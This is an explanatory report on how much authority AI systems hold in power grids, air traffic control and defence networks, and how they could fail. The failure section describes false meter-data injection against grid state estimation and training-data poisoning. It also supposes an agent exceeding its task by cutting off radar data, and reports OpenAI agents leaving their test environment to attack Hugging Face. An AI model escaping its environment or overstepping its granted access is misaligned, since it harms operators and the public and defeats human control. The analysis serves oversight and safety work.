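# Human authority over AI in power grids, air traffic control and defence networks

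## What does human authority over an AI system mean in a grid, an airspace or a defence network?

Human authority over an AI system means that identified people can set its limits, approve or refuse its actions, and override or withdraw it, and that they answer for the result. This report covers that authority in the grids that deliver electricity, the services that manage air traffic, and the networks that armed forces use to watch for attack, pass orders and direct weapons. Companies and governments are connecting AI to all three.

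Power grids, air traffic control and defence networks have long used automation, and much of it already acts without human approval. An engineer can tell from a conventional protection relay's settings what it will do, but an AI model trained on data has no such list of rules to read. A bad command can black out a region, bring two aircraft too close together or kill people. Switching the machine off is not always safe, because the grid or the aircraft still need to be controlled.

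### Who runs the three systems

A grid stores very little of the power it carries, so generation has to match demand from one second to the next. When they match, the grid's frequency, the rate at which the alternating current completes its cycles, stays at 50 hertz (Hz) in Europe and 60 in North America. Frequency falls when demand exceeds generation and rises when generation exceeds demand. In Great Britain the National Energy System Operator (NESO) keeps the balance, though it owns none of the lines. NESO's *What does the Electricity National Control Centre do?* describes staff who forecast demand minute by minute from the weather and people's habits, such as turning on the television for a football final. Every half hour generators submit prices for raising or lowering their output, and the control room takes the cheapest mix that matches generation to demand. It also holds enough reserve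 to cover the loss of the largest single source.

People do only part of this balancing. *Fast Frequency Response Concepts and Bulk Power System Reliability Needs* (2020), from the North American reliability body NERC, divides frequency control into primary, secondary and tertiary. In primary control, automatic controllers at power stations and batteries change output when they measure a change in frequency. In secondary control, central software returns the frequency to its nominal value. Control room staff take part in tertiary control, which is slower and mostly involves rearranging generation so that the reserves are free again.

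Air traffic control has a similar split between fast and slow work, but people do both. Controllers in towers, approach units and en route centres talk to pilots and maintain separation, the minimum distance between aircraft, which in cruise is typically five nautical miles sideways or 1,000 feet vertically. Traffic managers work further ahead, trying to keep the number of flights heading for an airport or a block of airspace below what its controllers can handle. In the United States they work from a Command Center in Virginia. Aero Corner's *What Is a Ground Stop?* explains that the Command Center has the final say on every national flow measure and never speaks to pilots. The measures listed in the FAA's *Air Traffic Control System Command Center (ATCSCC)* include reroutes, ground stops and programmes that delay departures. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical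 Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) stresses that people bear the ultimate responsibility for safety, from the planners working years ahead to the controller at the screen.

Defence is less uniform and includes three relevant kinds of work: air defence, command networks and network security. In air defence, radars detect an object, operators and software identify it, and a commander or an operator with delegated authority decides whether to fire, under rules of engagement that superiors have written. A mistake may bring down an airliner. Command networks carry reports up and orders down, and their software sorts sensor data and may propose targets or plans. Network security staff watch these networks for intruders and disconnect machines that look compromised. A mistake by these staff may cut off a headquarters' communications for an hour.

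### From the sensor to the control room

Several layers of computers lie between a sensor on a transformer and a person who can act on its reading. Engineers commonly sort these layers with the Purdue model, which comes from factory automation and numbers them from 0, at the equipment, to 5, in the company's offices. The lower layers are operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, as distinct from office IT. The table follows joint guidance on AI in OT from CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cyber security agencies, with grid examples added.

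| Level | What sits there | Example in a grid | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Current sensor, circuit breaker | Source of data for training models |
| 1: local controllers | Devices that regulate one process automatically | Controller that opens the breaker | Small pre-trained models that flag anomalies, balance load or hold a safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Software and screens for one process | Substation display | Early warning of equipment trouble |
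| 3: site-wide supervisory | Records and support for the whole operation | Archive of readings | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office systems | Planning and purchasing | Language models, AI agents, analysis of exported data |

The scheme fits a national control room only loosely, because the room's supervisory software reaches many substations at once. Nobody designed the scheme for radars or missile batteries either. Its order still applies, running from sensor to local processor to operator's display to wider planning system.

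An AI system's level gives a first indication of how much stands between its output and the equipment. A model at level 1 may be able to open a breaker, but a language model at level 4 can do so only if someone has given it a path to the lower levels, such as a login to the supervisory software or an operator who types in whatever the model suggests.

### What the AI does, and how far it may go

AI can have four different jobs in these systems. The mildest is forecasting things like tomorrow's demand, the traffic in a sector at noon, or the likely track of a missile. A forecast doesn't control equipment, but people use it to buy reserve capacity and schedule staff, so a wrong forecast affects the grid or the airspace through their decisions.

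The next job is recommending, in which the software compares possible actions and shows an operator one or more of them. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe one example, GridOptions, as the first AI decision-support tool in the control room of a transmission operator. It presents evidence for and against a range of options, whereas a simpler tool would offer one answer to accept or reject. Its designers hope this will keep operators from either trusting the tool blindly or dismissing it entirely.

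In closed-loop control, the AI's output changes the equipment directly, with no person approving each action. CISA and ASD's ACSC urge caution because trouble can escalate before operators notice it, and they would limit active control by AI without a person in the loop. They are stricter about language models, which they say almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology.

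An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a series of actions through other programs or equipment. It can take a wider variety of actions than a closed-loop controller. A voltage controller, for example, raises or lowers one quantity within a known range, and an engineer can check both ends of that range. An agent with a dozen tools chooses which to use and in what order, and nobody can list every sequence in advance.

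How much authority an AI system has depends on both its job and the point at which a person can intervene. An agent might only draft switching plans for an engineer to read, while a simple controller with a single output can act by itself. Suppose a power line is carrying too much current and the remedy is to lower the output of a certain power station. Software limited to advice suggests this, and the operator gives the order. With action by consent, the software prepares the order and sends it once the operator approves; the operator is "in the loop". With action unless vetoed, the software announces that it will send the order after a set time, for example 60 seconds, and does so unless the operator objects. The operator is then "on the loop", a term that also covers systems that act immediately but that a person can interrupt. At the highest level of AI authority, the software sends the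 order without consulting the operator, who finds it in the log.

Consent and veto differ only in what happens when the operator does nothing. If the operator is busy, confused or out of the room, a system that needs consent waits, while a system subject to veto goes ahead. Which default is safer depends on whether inaction is itself dangerous. A veto period can also be too short to be useful. If the operator has ten seconds to judge a plan that takes two minutes to understand, the system is in effect acting alone.

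Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, match arrangements of this kind to tasks. They would require human approval for restoring service after an outage, accept supervision with a right to override for steady operation, and fully automate stabilisation within milliseconds, since people are too slow for it. They add a fourth arrangement, "human in command", mainly for crises, in which people define goals, safety limits and the thresholds for escalation. The scheme is useful, but its entry for full automation is awkward. It lists the human role as "None" yet requires the system to stay within predefined safety constraints, which somebody must have defined. Command in their sense is better understood as underlying every other arrangement, including full automation. They also note that several modes may operate at the same time, which is consistent with this reading.

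### The four powers

Human authority is therefore several powers, and a person can hold one without the others.

People first set the AI's limits, deciding in advance what it may change, by how much, and under what conditions it must stop or call for help. An AI that is free to act unaided within these limits has bounded autonomy. The people who set the limits often work far from the control room. They include engineers, regulators, ministers and the staff officers who write rules of engagement.

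Approval happens at the moment of action. The person approving must be present, understand the proposal, and have both time to refuse it and an alternative.

Operators can override an AI system by countermanding a particular action, or withdraw it by taking it out of service. Both depend on what can do the work without the AI. If a demand forecasting model goes wrong, staff can fall back on demand curves from previous years, which NESO's forecasters sometimes use anyway. But if an AI controller is holding a voltage steady from second to second, staff cannot in practice use their right to withdraw it unless conventional automation or a trained crew is ready to take over.

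The last part of authority is answering for the result, which means explaining what happened, putting it right and bearing the consequences. CISA and ASD's ACSC state that humans are responsible for functional safety, whatever tools they use. But holding people responsible requires a clear standard, because they can always claim to have kept within vague limits. After a disturbance on the British grid cut off more than a million customers on 9 August 2019, investigators had to ask whether the system operator had done what the rules required. Bell (2026), in *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, an independent study for the energy regulator Ofgem, found the rules on frequency too unclear for an investigation to be sure of reaching a firm answer. That problem existed before anyone added a learned model to the decision chain.

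### How time decides which power is usable

The clearest case is the sudden loss of a power station. Suppose the spinning generators on a 50 Hz grid have a combined rating S of 25,000 megavolt-amperes (MVA, treated here as equal to megawatts, MW). Their inertia constant H is 4 seconds, so their rotating mass stores enough energy to supply their full rated output for 4 seconds. This energy is H × S, or 100,000 megawatt-seconds. If a station supplying 1,000 MW drops out and demand stays the same, the missing 1,000 MW comes from this stored energy, and the machines slow down.

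Kinetic energy varies with the square of speed, and frequency is proportional to speed. A small percentage fall in energy therefore goes with half that percentage fall in frequency, which is where the 2 in the formula comes from:

initial rate of fall = f0 × ΔP / (2 × H × S) = 50 × 1,000 / (2 × 4 × 25,000) = 0.25 Hz per second

If nothing responded, the frequency would fall by 1 Hz in about 4 seconds. Bell notes that relays in Britain begin to disconnect customers automatically at 48.8 Hz, the first of eight stages. The grid in the example would reach that frequency in 4.8 seconds. This figure is rough because some loads draw less power and generators start to respond as frequency drops, and NERC warns against treating the initial rate as more than an approximation. Even a more precise estimate would not leave a person enough time to notice the alarm, understand it, choose a remedy and approve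 it.

Even some automatic responses are too slow. European rules require primary control to start within 2 seconds and allow it up to 30 seconds to deploy fully, according to FAU (2025), a German university's early note on the 2025 Iberian blackout. A continental grid can tolerate that delay because it has far more rotating mass, but the frequency of the grid in the example would have fallen by half a hertz before the response had to begin.

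So people have to exercise authority over those seconds through settings they choose beforehand, and Britain is a good example of how they choose them. Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision* (2026) lowers the minimum inertia that NESO must keep on the system from 120 to 102 gigavolt-ampere-seconds, close to the 100 in the example. An earlier decision had already lowered it from 140. For the same loss of 1,000 MW, the formula gives 6.7 seconds to reach 48.8 Hz at 140, 5.8 at 120 and 4.9 at 102. To compensate, NESO will buy another 200 MW of very fast response, a service that batteries can provide. NESO calculates that this cuts the risk of frequency falling below 49.2 Hz from once in 7.3 years to once in 23, while the lower minimum saves up to £96 million a year.

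The decision on those few seconds took more than a year. NESO submitted the proposal in May 2025 after a panel vote of four in favour and three abstentions. Ofgem consulted the industry and commissioned Bell's review. It refused approval in December because it wanted clearer evidence, then gave approval in May 2026. NESO now plans to make the reduction in two steps and run the trial for at least ten weeks instead of five. The process shows people taking limits seriously, because named bodies decided on a specific number, an objection changed the outcome, and a test will come before the final step.

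None of this machinery has to involve AI, but it is already coming to rely more on software and less on physics. A spinning mass releases its energy without any measurement or decision, while a battery delivers only if its controller works. Bell therefore recommends that the sector take steps to assure the reliability of controller software and to manage its updates. A controller trained by machine learning would have the same few seconds to respond, and its owners would have to set its limits just as far ahead.

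Settings made beforehand cover only what the people who chose them foresaw. On 28 April 2025 the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed because voltage rose out of control. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the European grid operators' investigation, shows that a first large block of generation tripped at 12:32:57 and that the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected by 12:33:21, 24 seconds later. Spain had shunt reactors that could have lowered the voltage, but only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Operators had to connect the rest by hand and ran out of time. Automatic load shedding worked as designed, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, but it was meant mainly for falling frequency and could not stop a cascade driven by rising voltage. The panel wants the reactors switched automatically in future, which would leave people to decide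 in advance when that should happen.

The same control rooms also handle problems that leave plenty of time for a person to approve a response. An overhead line can often carry more than its continuous rating for a limited time. Bell gives the example of a line with a 20-minute rating, which should be fine if the operator reduces the flow within 20 minutes. Software could propose a remedy and wait for approval. The authority AI should have differs so much between an overloaded line and a lost power station that it would be a mistake to ask about the grid as a whole.

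Air traffic decisions span a longer range of time. Flow planning in Europe begins up to seven days ahead, which Leyli-abadi and colleagues think gives people ample time to review the software's recommendations. When a storm closes a route, traffic managers usually have minutes or more to compare reroutes, and they can hold departures on the ground while they decide. Controllers have less time to keep aircraft apart. Two jets flying head-on at 480 knots each close 16 nautical miles a minute, so a controller who spots the conflict when they are 40 miles apart has a little over two minutes before they are within five. In that time the controller can approve a turn suggested by the software, but can't work out the reason for the suggestion.

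In missile defence, an operator can have only seconds to act. A ship's radar 20 metres above the sea cannot detect a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away, because the curve of the earth hides it. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives in about 93 seconds; at 900 metres per second, it arrives in about 31. Tracking, identification and the interceptor's flight must all fit within that time. An operator may still be able to press a button, or to stop a launch that looks wrong, but has almost no time to investigate. Nobody can pause the situation, as a ground stop does for air traffic, and a wrong launch may be impossible to take back. US defence policy calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. In a 31-second engagement, people have to exercise most of that judgment beforehand, when they decide which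 kinds of target the system may engage, in which direction and for how many hours, and who may switch it to automatic.

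## How much authority does AI already have in these systems?

As of late 2026, nearly all the AI that grid operators and air traffic services are known to use makes forecasts or recommendations, and a person still gives the order. Armed forces describe their targeting software the same way, though by some accounts the person has only seconds to decide. The clearest examples of machine-learning software acting on its own are in network defence, where it disconnects machines that look compromised, and in battery trading.

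| System | Status in December 2026 | Degree of authority |
|---|---|---|
| SMART, US software for planning air routes | Nationwide use, still in validation | Recommends; several people can decline |
| AI to avoid vapour trails over the Atlantic | Trials scheduled for two winters | Recommends; controllers give the instruction |
| Solar and demand forecasting for grids | In use | Forecasts |
| GridOptions, for overloaded power lines | In a control room | Recommends |
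| GridFM and the Genesis Mission's grid work | Research | Analyses, with no control of equipment |
| Software that trades for grid batteries | In commercial use | Acts unaided within market and equipment limits |
| Maven, US military targeting software | In use | Recommends |
| Automatic isolation of hacked computers | In commercial use; military settings mostly secret | Acts unaided; staff can reverse it |
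| US Autonomous Warfare Command | Planned | None yet |

### Air traffic

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began using SMART, short for Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories, on 21 September 2026 at the three main airports around Washington. Its maker is Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company that already sold similar software to Alaska Airlines and other carriers. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years and, according to ExecutiveGov's *FAA Launches AI-Supported SMART Airspace Planning Tool*, also covers a new data platform for the Command Center.

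SMART uses about 200 streams of data, including airline schedules, weather, runway closures, airport capacity and the number of controllers on duty, to predict where traffic will exceed the capacity of an airport or a block of airspace. It then proposes other routes or departure times. The FAA's fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, describes a "planning layer" that works alongside existing systems, mainly before flights depart. The purpose is to cut delays and cancellations. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* states that the tool is not meant to improve safety.

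SMART recommends reroutes, and a flight keeps its old route if nobody acts on the suggestion. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026) describes the approval process. A suggestion goes first to the Command Center, where staff can forward it to the local facilities concerned. If they accept it, it goes to the airline, which can still decline. The airline's dispatchers, who plan flights and support them from the ground, handle the change. At launch, the FAA said that its staff review every recommendation and that local managers may decline any of them, as MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports* reported.

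Phillip Buckendorf, who runs SMART's maker, Air Space Intelligence, said in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that "the machine never makes a decision". Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI". Their description fits the design, but having several people in the chain does not guarantee several independent checks. If the manager, the local facility and the dispatcher all look at the same wrong forecast, each may accept the reroute because of the same error. A dispatcher with a separate weather service is a better safeguard than a third person looking at SMART's map.

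Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, immediately objected that the FAA should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs for an unproven AI air traffic control system". By 2 October he had spoken to FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford, and the conversation had eased some of his worries, according to Graham's *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). But a week later he and five other representatives led a call for the FAA to pause its use of the tool, according to Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause* (2026).

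In their letter, which Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, the lawmakers said they had heard that some frontline staff learned of the launch only days ahead, or not at all. They asked what training staff had received, how the FAA recorded refusals, and whether a controller could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it. The last question is central to who holds authority, because a manager's acceptance might leave the controller free to refuse, or it might make the recommendation close to an instruction.

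The controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, neither endorsed nor opposed SMART. In WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the union said it had played no part in designing, testing or implementing the tool and so could not say how it would affect controllers' work. Its lack of involvement is a real gap, because the case for SMART depends on human judgment. Jim Starnes, a Delta dispatcher who speaks for the dispatchers' union, was also reserved, saying that the tool was new and that "we don't know yet".

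The FAA had planned to evaluate SMART for 90 days before going nationwide. At the launch, Duffy said "we slow roll this" and pointed to the following summer for gradual improvement. The agency added the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the agency extended SMART to all 22 en route centres, which handle aircraft between airports, on 10 November, day 50 of the 90. In June, an FAA adviser had spoken of a still narrower "bounded introduction" for traffic at 24,000 feet and above, according to CAPA's *US FAA remains on track for SMART software deployment* (2026).

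The results so far are small. By 10 November SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day, out of roughly 44,000 that the FAA handles daily. For much of the period, though, the tool covered only one region. Delta says that 29 of its flights took SMART reroutes around weather in Atlanta on 4 November. If the FAA counts flights the same way, those 29 make up about a sixth of the total.

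Delta also says that FAA facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, or 86%. The eight refusals are evidence that local staff can reject a recommendation. The high acceptance rate is harder to interpret, because either good advice or inattentive staff would produce it. To tell which explanation is right, the FAA would need to know how many of the accepted reroutes were poor and how many poor ones staff caught.

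Three days after the expansion, the FAA stopped flights nationwide for more than four hours. Bedford later traced the trouble to a contractor's technician in Arkansas, who forced through a router installation after a first attempt failed. A flood of messages then overloaded ageing copper lines, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *FAA chief explains cause of chaos that hobbled U.S. air traffic* (2026). The FAA ruled out SMART as a cause because it does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system, AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout* reported. The timing still hurt confidence in the tool. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats objected to the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" and asked for the data behind it. They also cited reports of retaliation against FAA employees who had raised safety concerns, according to CNA's *US lawmakers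 raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*.

At a House hearing on 1 December, Bedford said that the FAA was still validating SMART with airlines and had expanded it because airlines and others wanted to try it on more routes. He said its forecasts could have helped planners route flights around a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, forcing 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He added that the software runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres and that a safety officer works on the project. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reported that Bedford named no benchmarks when Representative Hank Johnson asked which ones would show that SMART was ready to expand. The separation from controllers' systems is a good reason to think the immediate danger is low, but without a benchmark chosen beforehand,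 officials could call almost any result a success.

European services also keep AI to planning and advice. The Maastricht centre, which controls high-altitude traffic over the Low Countries and north-west Germany, has a machine-learning tool that predicts how complex traffic will be. It helps staff decide when to open and close sectors, which are blocks of airspace with their own controllers. Santurbano, in *Keynote Presentation by J Santurbano*, counts it as the first use of machine learning in air traffic management. The tool influences how many controllers are on duty but does not direct aircraft.

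Britain plans to let AI influence aircraft in flight. In Operation Blue Skies, models will predict where aircraft would leave lasting, warming vapour trails over the eastern Atlantic, and some flights will then fly slightly higher or lower. The Aerospace Technology Institute's *Operation Blue Skies Takes Off* lists 20 to 40 test days in each of the winters of 2026–27 and 2027–28. Controllers will pass on the changes through their normal channels at quieter times of day. International Airport Review puts the traffic during trial hours at about 10,000 flights a year. A separate British project, Bluebird, is testing AI agents that do the controller's job, but they instruct only simulated aircraft. They failed their first trial, according to CANSO, the air navigation providers' trade body.

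### Power grids

Grid operators use learned models mainly for forecasting. In Britain, NESO takes solar forecasts from Open Climate Fix, a non-profit that trains models on satellite images and weather data. Control room staff cannot directly measure the output of most rooftop panels. They see only that demand drops when the sun comes out and jumps back when cloud arrives. Better cloud forecasts let them hold less reserve to cover these swings.

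Fewer tools recommend actions. The Dutch operator TenneT uses GridOptions, the decision-support tool already described, to find ways to relieve lines that will be overloaded the next day by changing which circuits connect at a substation. California's grid operator said in 2025 that it would test a language-model product called Genie on the reports it receives about equipment outages, which staff otherwise have to search by hand. Although this is office work, a missed outage may lead engineers to plan on using a line that is out of service.

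Machine-learning models are also moving closer to the equipment. The American company Utilidata sells a module with an Nvidia processor that sits in an electricity meter and analyses readings on the spot, for instance to detect a charging car. Disconnecting the car would require much more authority than detecting it, and product announcements do not always make clear which function a utility has switched on.

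Batteries come nearest to closed-loop control. Tesla's Autobidder forecasts prices partly with machine learning, submits bids to the electricity market and runs the battery accordingly, with no person approving each trade. The Hornsdale battery in South Australia has operated this way for years, so a machine-learned forecast affects how much power flows into the grid. But it is the battery's owner who has delegated this decision to AI. The grid operator uses its own software to accept or reject the bids every five minutes, and can limit what the battery does.

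There seems to be no public record of a grid operator letting a learned model, including a language-model agent, switch its lines or set its voltages in closed loop. In the closest published case, from 2020, Ruisheng Diao and colleagues described a trained agent in the control centre of China's Jiangsu province. The agent exchanged data with the grid's management software every five minutes, but the reported results came from snapshots of the grid, not from orders carried out on it. Operators may have gone further without publishing it.

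The US Energy Department's Genesis Mission, set up by presidential order in November 2025, is at an earlier stage. It combines AI with the national laboratories' supercomputers and data, and one of its aims is to modernise the grid. So far it has produced only research programmes and partnerships, so it counts as an announcement.

GridFM, an open-source project whose participants include IBM and the Canadian utility Hydro-Québec, is an example of what such research might give an operator. Engineers constantly calculate power flow, which means working out the voltages and the load on each line from the demand and generation at every point. Conventional software solves the equations by repeated approximation. GridFM's developers instead train a model on many solved cases, hiding some of the values so that it learns to fill them in. The trained model then estimates a new case in one pass.

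The gain in speed matters because there are so many cases to check. A grid with 5,000 lines has 5,000 possible single failures but about 12.5 million possible pairs. Checking every pair on one processor would take more than 14 days at a tenth of a second per case, but about three and a half hours at a thousandth of a second. Engineers could then run the exact calculation on the pairs that look dangerous. The model has no authority over equipment when used this way, but it determines which dangers the engineers look at, and they may not recheck a pair it wrongly classifies as safe.

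### Defence

General-purpose AI models are available on classified military networks. In November 2024 Anthropic and the software company Palantir announced that US defence and intelligence agencies could use the model Claude on a network cleared for secret data. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified use in February 2026, just after the Defense Department fell out with Anthropic over which uses the company would allow. These announcements establish that staff can use the models, but not whether they use them to summarise reports or to help choose bombing targets.

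The evidence on targeting is firmer. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, combines satellite images, radar tracks and other reports on one map and marks possible targets. A senior technology official at US Central Command told Bloomberg in 2024 that its algorithms had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February, and that people checked every step. The Washington Post reported in March 2026 that Maven, with Claude built into it, had suggested and ranked targets for the US campaign against Iran. According to these reports, the software recommends targets and an officer approves them.

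A rule requiring human approval can stay the same while the work of approving changes a great deal. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that an Army corps using Maven could do, with about 20 people, the targeting work of a unit of some 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Some of the staff reduction surely comes from clerical work, but if the number of targets stays the same, each remaining person is responsible for a hundred times as many.

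An Israeli case suggests that human approval can be cursory. +972 Magazine reported in April 2024, citing six unnamed intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. The Israeli military disputed this, saying that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence and that analysts had to verify every target independently. Both accounts include a human in the loop, but they differ on whether that person was in a position to refuse. Outsiders cannot settle this without records of what officers examined and how often they rejected a target.

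The planned US Autonomous Warfare Command would give drones and other uncrewed weapons their own organisation. Creating it would determine who trains the units, sets requirements and is responsible for the forces. A weapon's freedom to fire would still depend on its design, the policy on autonomous weapons and the rules of engagement. The command could affect that freedom indirectly, because it would probably press for more autonomous warfare.

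In network defence, software already acts first and informs people afterwards. Microsoft's security products can disable a user account, or make the other computers on a network block traffic from a suspect machine, once the software identifies an attack in progress with high confidence. Staff can reverse these actions later. The British company Darktrace lets customers choose whether its software waits for confirmation or acts alone, and some require confirmation in office hours but allow automatic action at night.

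The argument for this delegation is that an intruder can spread through a network in minutes, while wrongly isolating one laptop does little harm. The argument is weaker when the machine carries a headquarters' orders or radar data. Armed forces also buy commercial security software, but they seldom publish which machines it may isolate without human approval. Under a Pentagon programme called Comply-to-Connect, network equipment can already refuse or quarantine devices that lack required updates, using simpler rules and no learned model.

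### Older automation that acts without approval

Conventional machines have long held much greater authority than any of these AI systems. In grids, central software sends power stations new output targets every few seconds. Airliners carry collision-avoidance equipment that tells pilots to climb or descend. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has fitted to ships since 1980, can find, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself once the crew has switched it to automatic.

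The protective relay is the most common example. One widely used type divides the voltage on a line by the current. Suppose a line has an impedance, or opposition to alternating current, of 40 ohms, and engineers have set its relay to trip below 32 ohms. In normal service the relay might measure 133,000 volts and 500 amperes, which gives 266 ohms. A short circuit halfway along the line leaves only 20 ohms between the relay and the fault, so the ratio falls below the setting and the relay signals the breaker to open. The line is dead within about a tenth of a second, without human approval and too quickly for anyone to give it.

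Engineers often add a backup setting, say 100 ohms with a delay of about a second, to catch faults on neighbouring lines that other relays have missed. Heavy load can trip it by mistake. At 110,000 volts and 1,200 amperes, the ratio of voltage to current on the example line is 92 ohms, which is below the setting even though nothing has short-circuited. On 14 August 2003, a backup relay in Ohio disconnected the overloaded Sammis–Star line in this way, setting off the fastest phase of a blackout that reached about 50 million people. The relay had operated exactly as set, and investigators could show why it tripped from the setting and the recorded measurements.

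## How could an AI system fail here, and how would the failure spread?

An AI system in a control room can fail because conditions have changed, its data is false, it makes something up, or its designers gave it the wrong goal or too much access. The damage spreads when other machines react to the error or make the same one. A learned model does not seem to have been a cause of any documented blackout or air traffic failure, so the best evidence comes from four large failures of ordinary equipment and software.

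### Faults in the model, its data or its goal

A model trained on past data can fail when conditions differ from those in its training, a problem called distribution shift. When governments closed offices and schools in spring 2020, electricity demand fell and its daily pattern changed. A forecasting model trained on earlier years had no comparable weeks to learn from, though control room staff knew why its forecast might be wrong.

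Gradual drift is harder to notice. Suppose a model learned to forecast demand when a region had 500 MW of rooftop solar, and the region now has 800 MW. On a sunny day when panels produce 70% of their rating, the extra panels supply 210 MW that the model doesn't account for, so its forecast of demand on the grid is 210 MW too high. On a cloudy day the error almost disappears. CISA and ASD's ACSC list drift as a known risk and add that changes to the physical process can also cause it.

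A model can also fail while working as designed, if its readings are false. Control room software checks meters against one another. If they show 300 MW entering a substation and 180 and 120 MW leaving it, the figures agree (ignoring losses). An intruder who changes only the 180 to 140 creates a gap of 40 MW, which the software flags. If the intruder also changes the 300 to 260, the figures agree again, and the incoming line is carrying 40 MW more than the operator knows.

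Yao Liu, Peng Ning and Michael Reiter showed in 2009 that false meter readings can mislead the software that estimates the state of a whole power grid. The software estimates the state x from readings z that should roughly equal Hx, where H describes the network. An attacker who knows H and controls enough meters can add Hc to the readings, where c is the error they want to introduce. The estimate then moves from x to x + c, but the mismatch between the readings and the estimate, which the software checks to detect bad data, stays the same. An AI model that takes this estimate as its input will base its advice on the wrong grid state.

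Data can be wrong even without an attack. On the afternoon of the August 2003 blackout, a tool at MISO, which coordinated the grid across much of the American Midwest, still counted an Ohio line as in service after the line tripped at 15:05. The tool therefore did not predict that losing a second line would cause an overload, and that second line tripped 27 minutes later, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004).

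False data can also enter a learned model during training. If a network-defence model learns what normal traffic looks like at a headquarters where an intruder is already copying files every night, it may treat the copying as normal. Deliberately corrupting the training data in this way is called data poisoning.

Language models can also invent information. A model that summarises outage reports, as the product on trial in California does, might state that a line is back in service when that appears in none of the reports. A person made a similar error in 2003. At 15:09 an engineer at MISO suspected that the grid model was failing because a certain line was out, but an operator replied, wrongly, that it was in service. The engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to make the model work on that basis, until the operator telephoned a neighbouring organisation to check. The analysis ran at 15:41,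 the minute in which Ohio lost its third major line. A language model could make the same mistake in fluent prose, and a busy operator would have as much reason to believe it as the engineer did.

Even with good data and a sound model, designers may leave something important out of the goal. Before the Iberian collapse of April 2025, power on the grid had been swinging back and forth, and French and Spanish operators followed an agreed procedure that damped these oscillations. ENTSO-E explains that the procedure also left lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though not beyond its permitted range. The operators had to consider both the oscillations and the voltage. A controller trained only to damp oscillations would have scored the result as a complete success.

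The same problem arises in air traffic planning. Software that minimises total minutes of delay will hold one flight for 280 minutes rather than 30 flights for ten minutes each, even if that flight's crew then runs out of legal working hours. Planners can add a rule about crew hours, but only if they foresee the problem.

An AI agent, which chooses its own steps, can exceed its task. Suppose staff give an agent administrator rights on an air-defence network and ask it to stop a suspicious login. It disables a shared account, which stops the login but also cuts off the radar data that headquarters received through that account. OpenAI agents exceeded their task much more seriously in July 2026, when they left their test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

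### Faults that machines amplify or share

Several controllers can each be safe alone and dangerous together. Imagine batteries whose controllers all measure the same shortfall of power, and suppose each one raises its output by 80% of what it measures before measuring again. With n controllers that each correct a fraction k:

new shortfall = (1 − n × k) × old shortfall

| Controllers | Shortfall at the start (MW) | After one cycle | After two | After three |
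|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | −60 | 36 | −22 |
| 3 | 100 | −140 | 196 | −274 |

When several battery controllers respond to the same power shortfall, their combined correction can overshoot and leave too much power on the grid. In this example, one controller restores balance quickly, and two overshoot before settling. With three, each round of corrections creates a larger imbalance than the one it was meant to fix, and the swings grow until equipment trips. The limit is n × k = 2, where n is the number of controllers and k is the fraction of the imbalance each one tries to correct per round. Testing a single battery would not reveal this limit.

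Grid engineers keep machines from overcorrecting together by using settings that give each one a fixed share of the correction. Those settings work because every owner can state how strongly a machine responds. A learned controller's response may vary in strength with conditions, and it may change when the vendor retrains the model. A similar problem could arise in air traffic if several airlines' planning tools all found the same gap in a line of storms and sent their flights through it.

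Common-mode failure, in which a single cause disables a system and its backup together, can happen without the systems interacting. Suppose two models check a grid for dangerous combinations of faults, and each misses one in 100. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same danger once in 10,000 cases. If they are copies of one model, both miss it once in 100 cases, so the second adds no protection. Most real pairs would fall somewhere between. If a tenth of each model's misses come from a shared cause, the two fail together about once in 925 cases, nearly 11 times as often as if their mistakes were independent.

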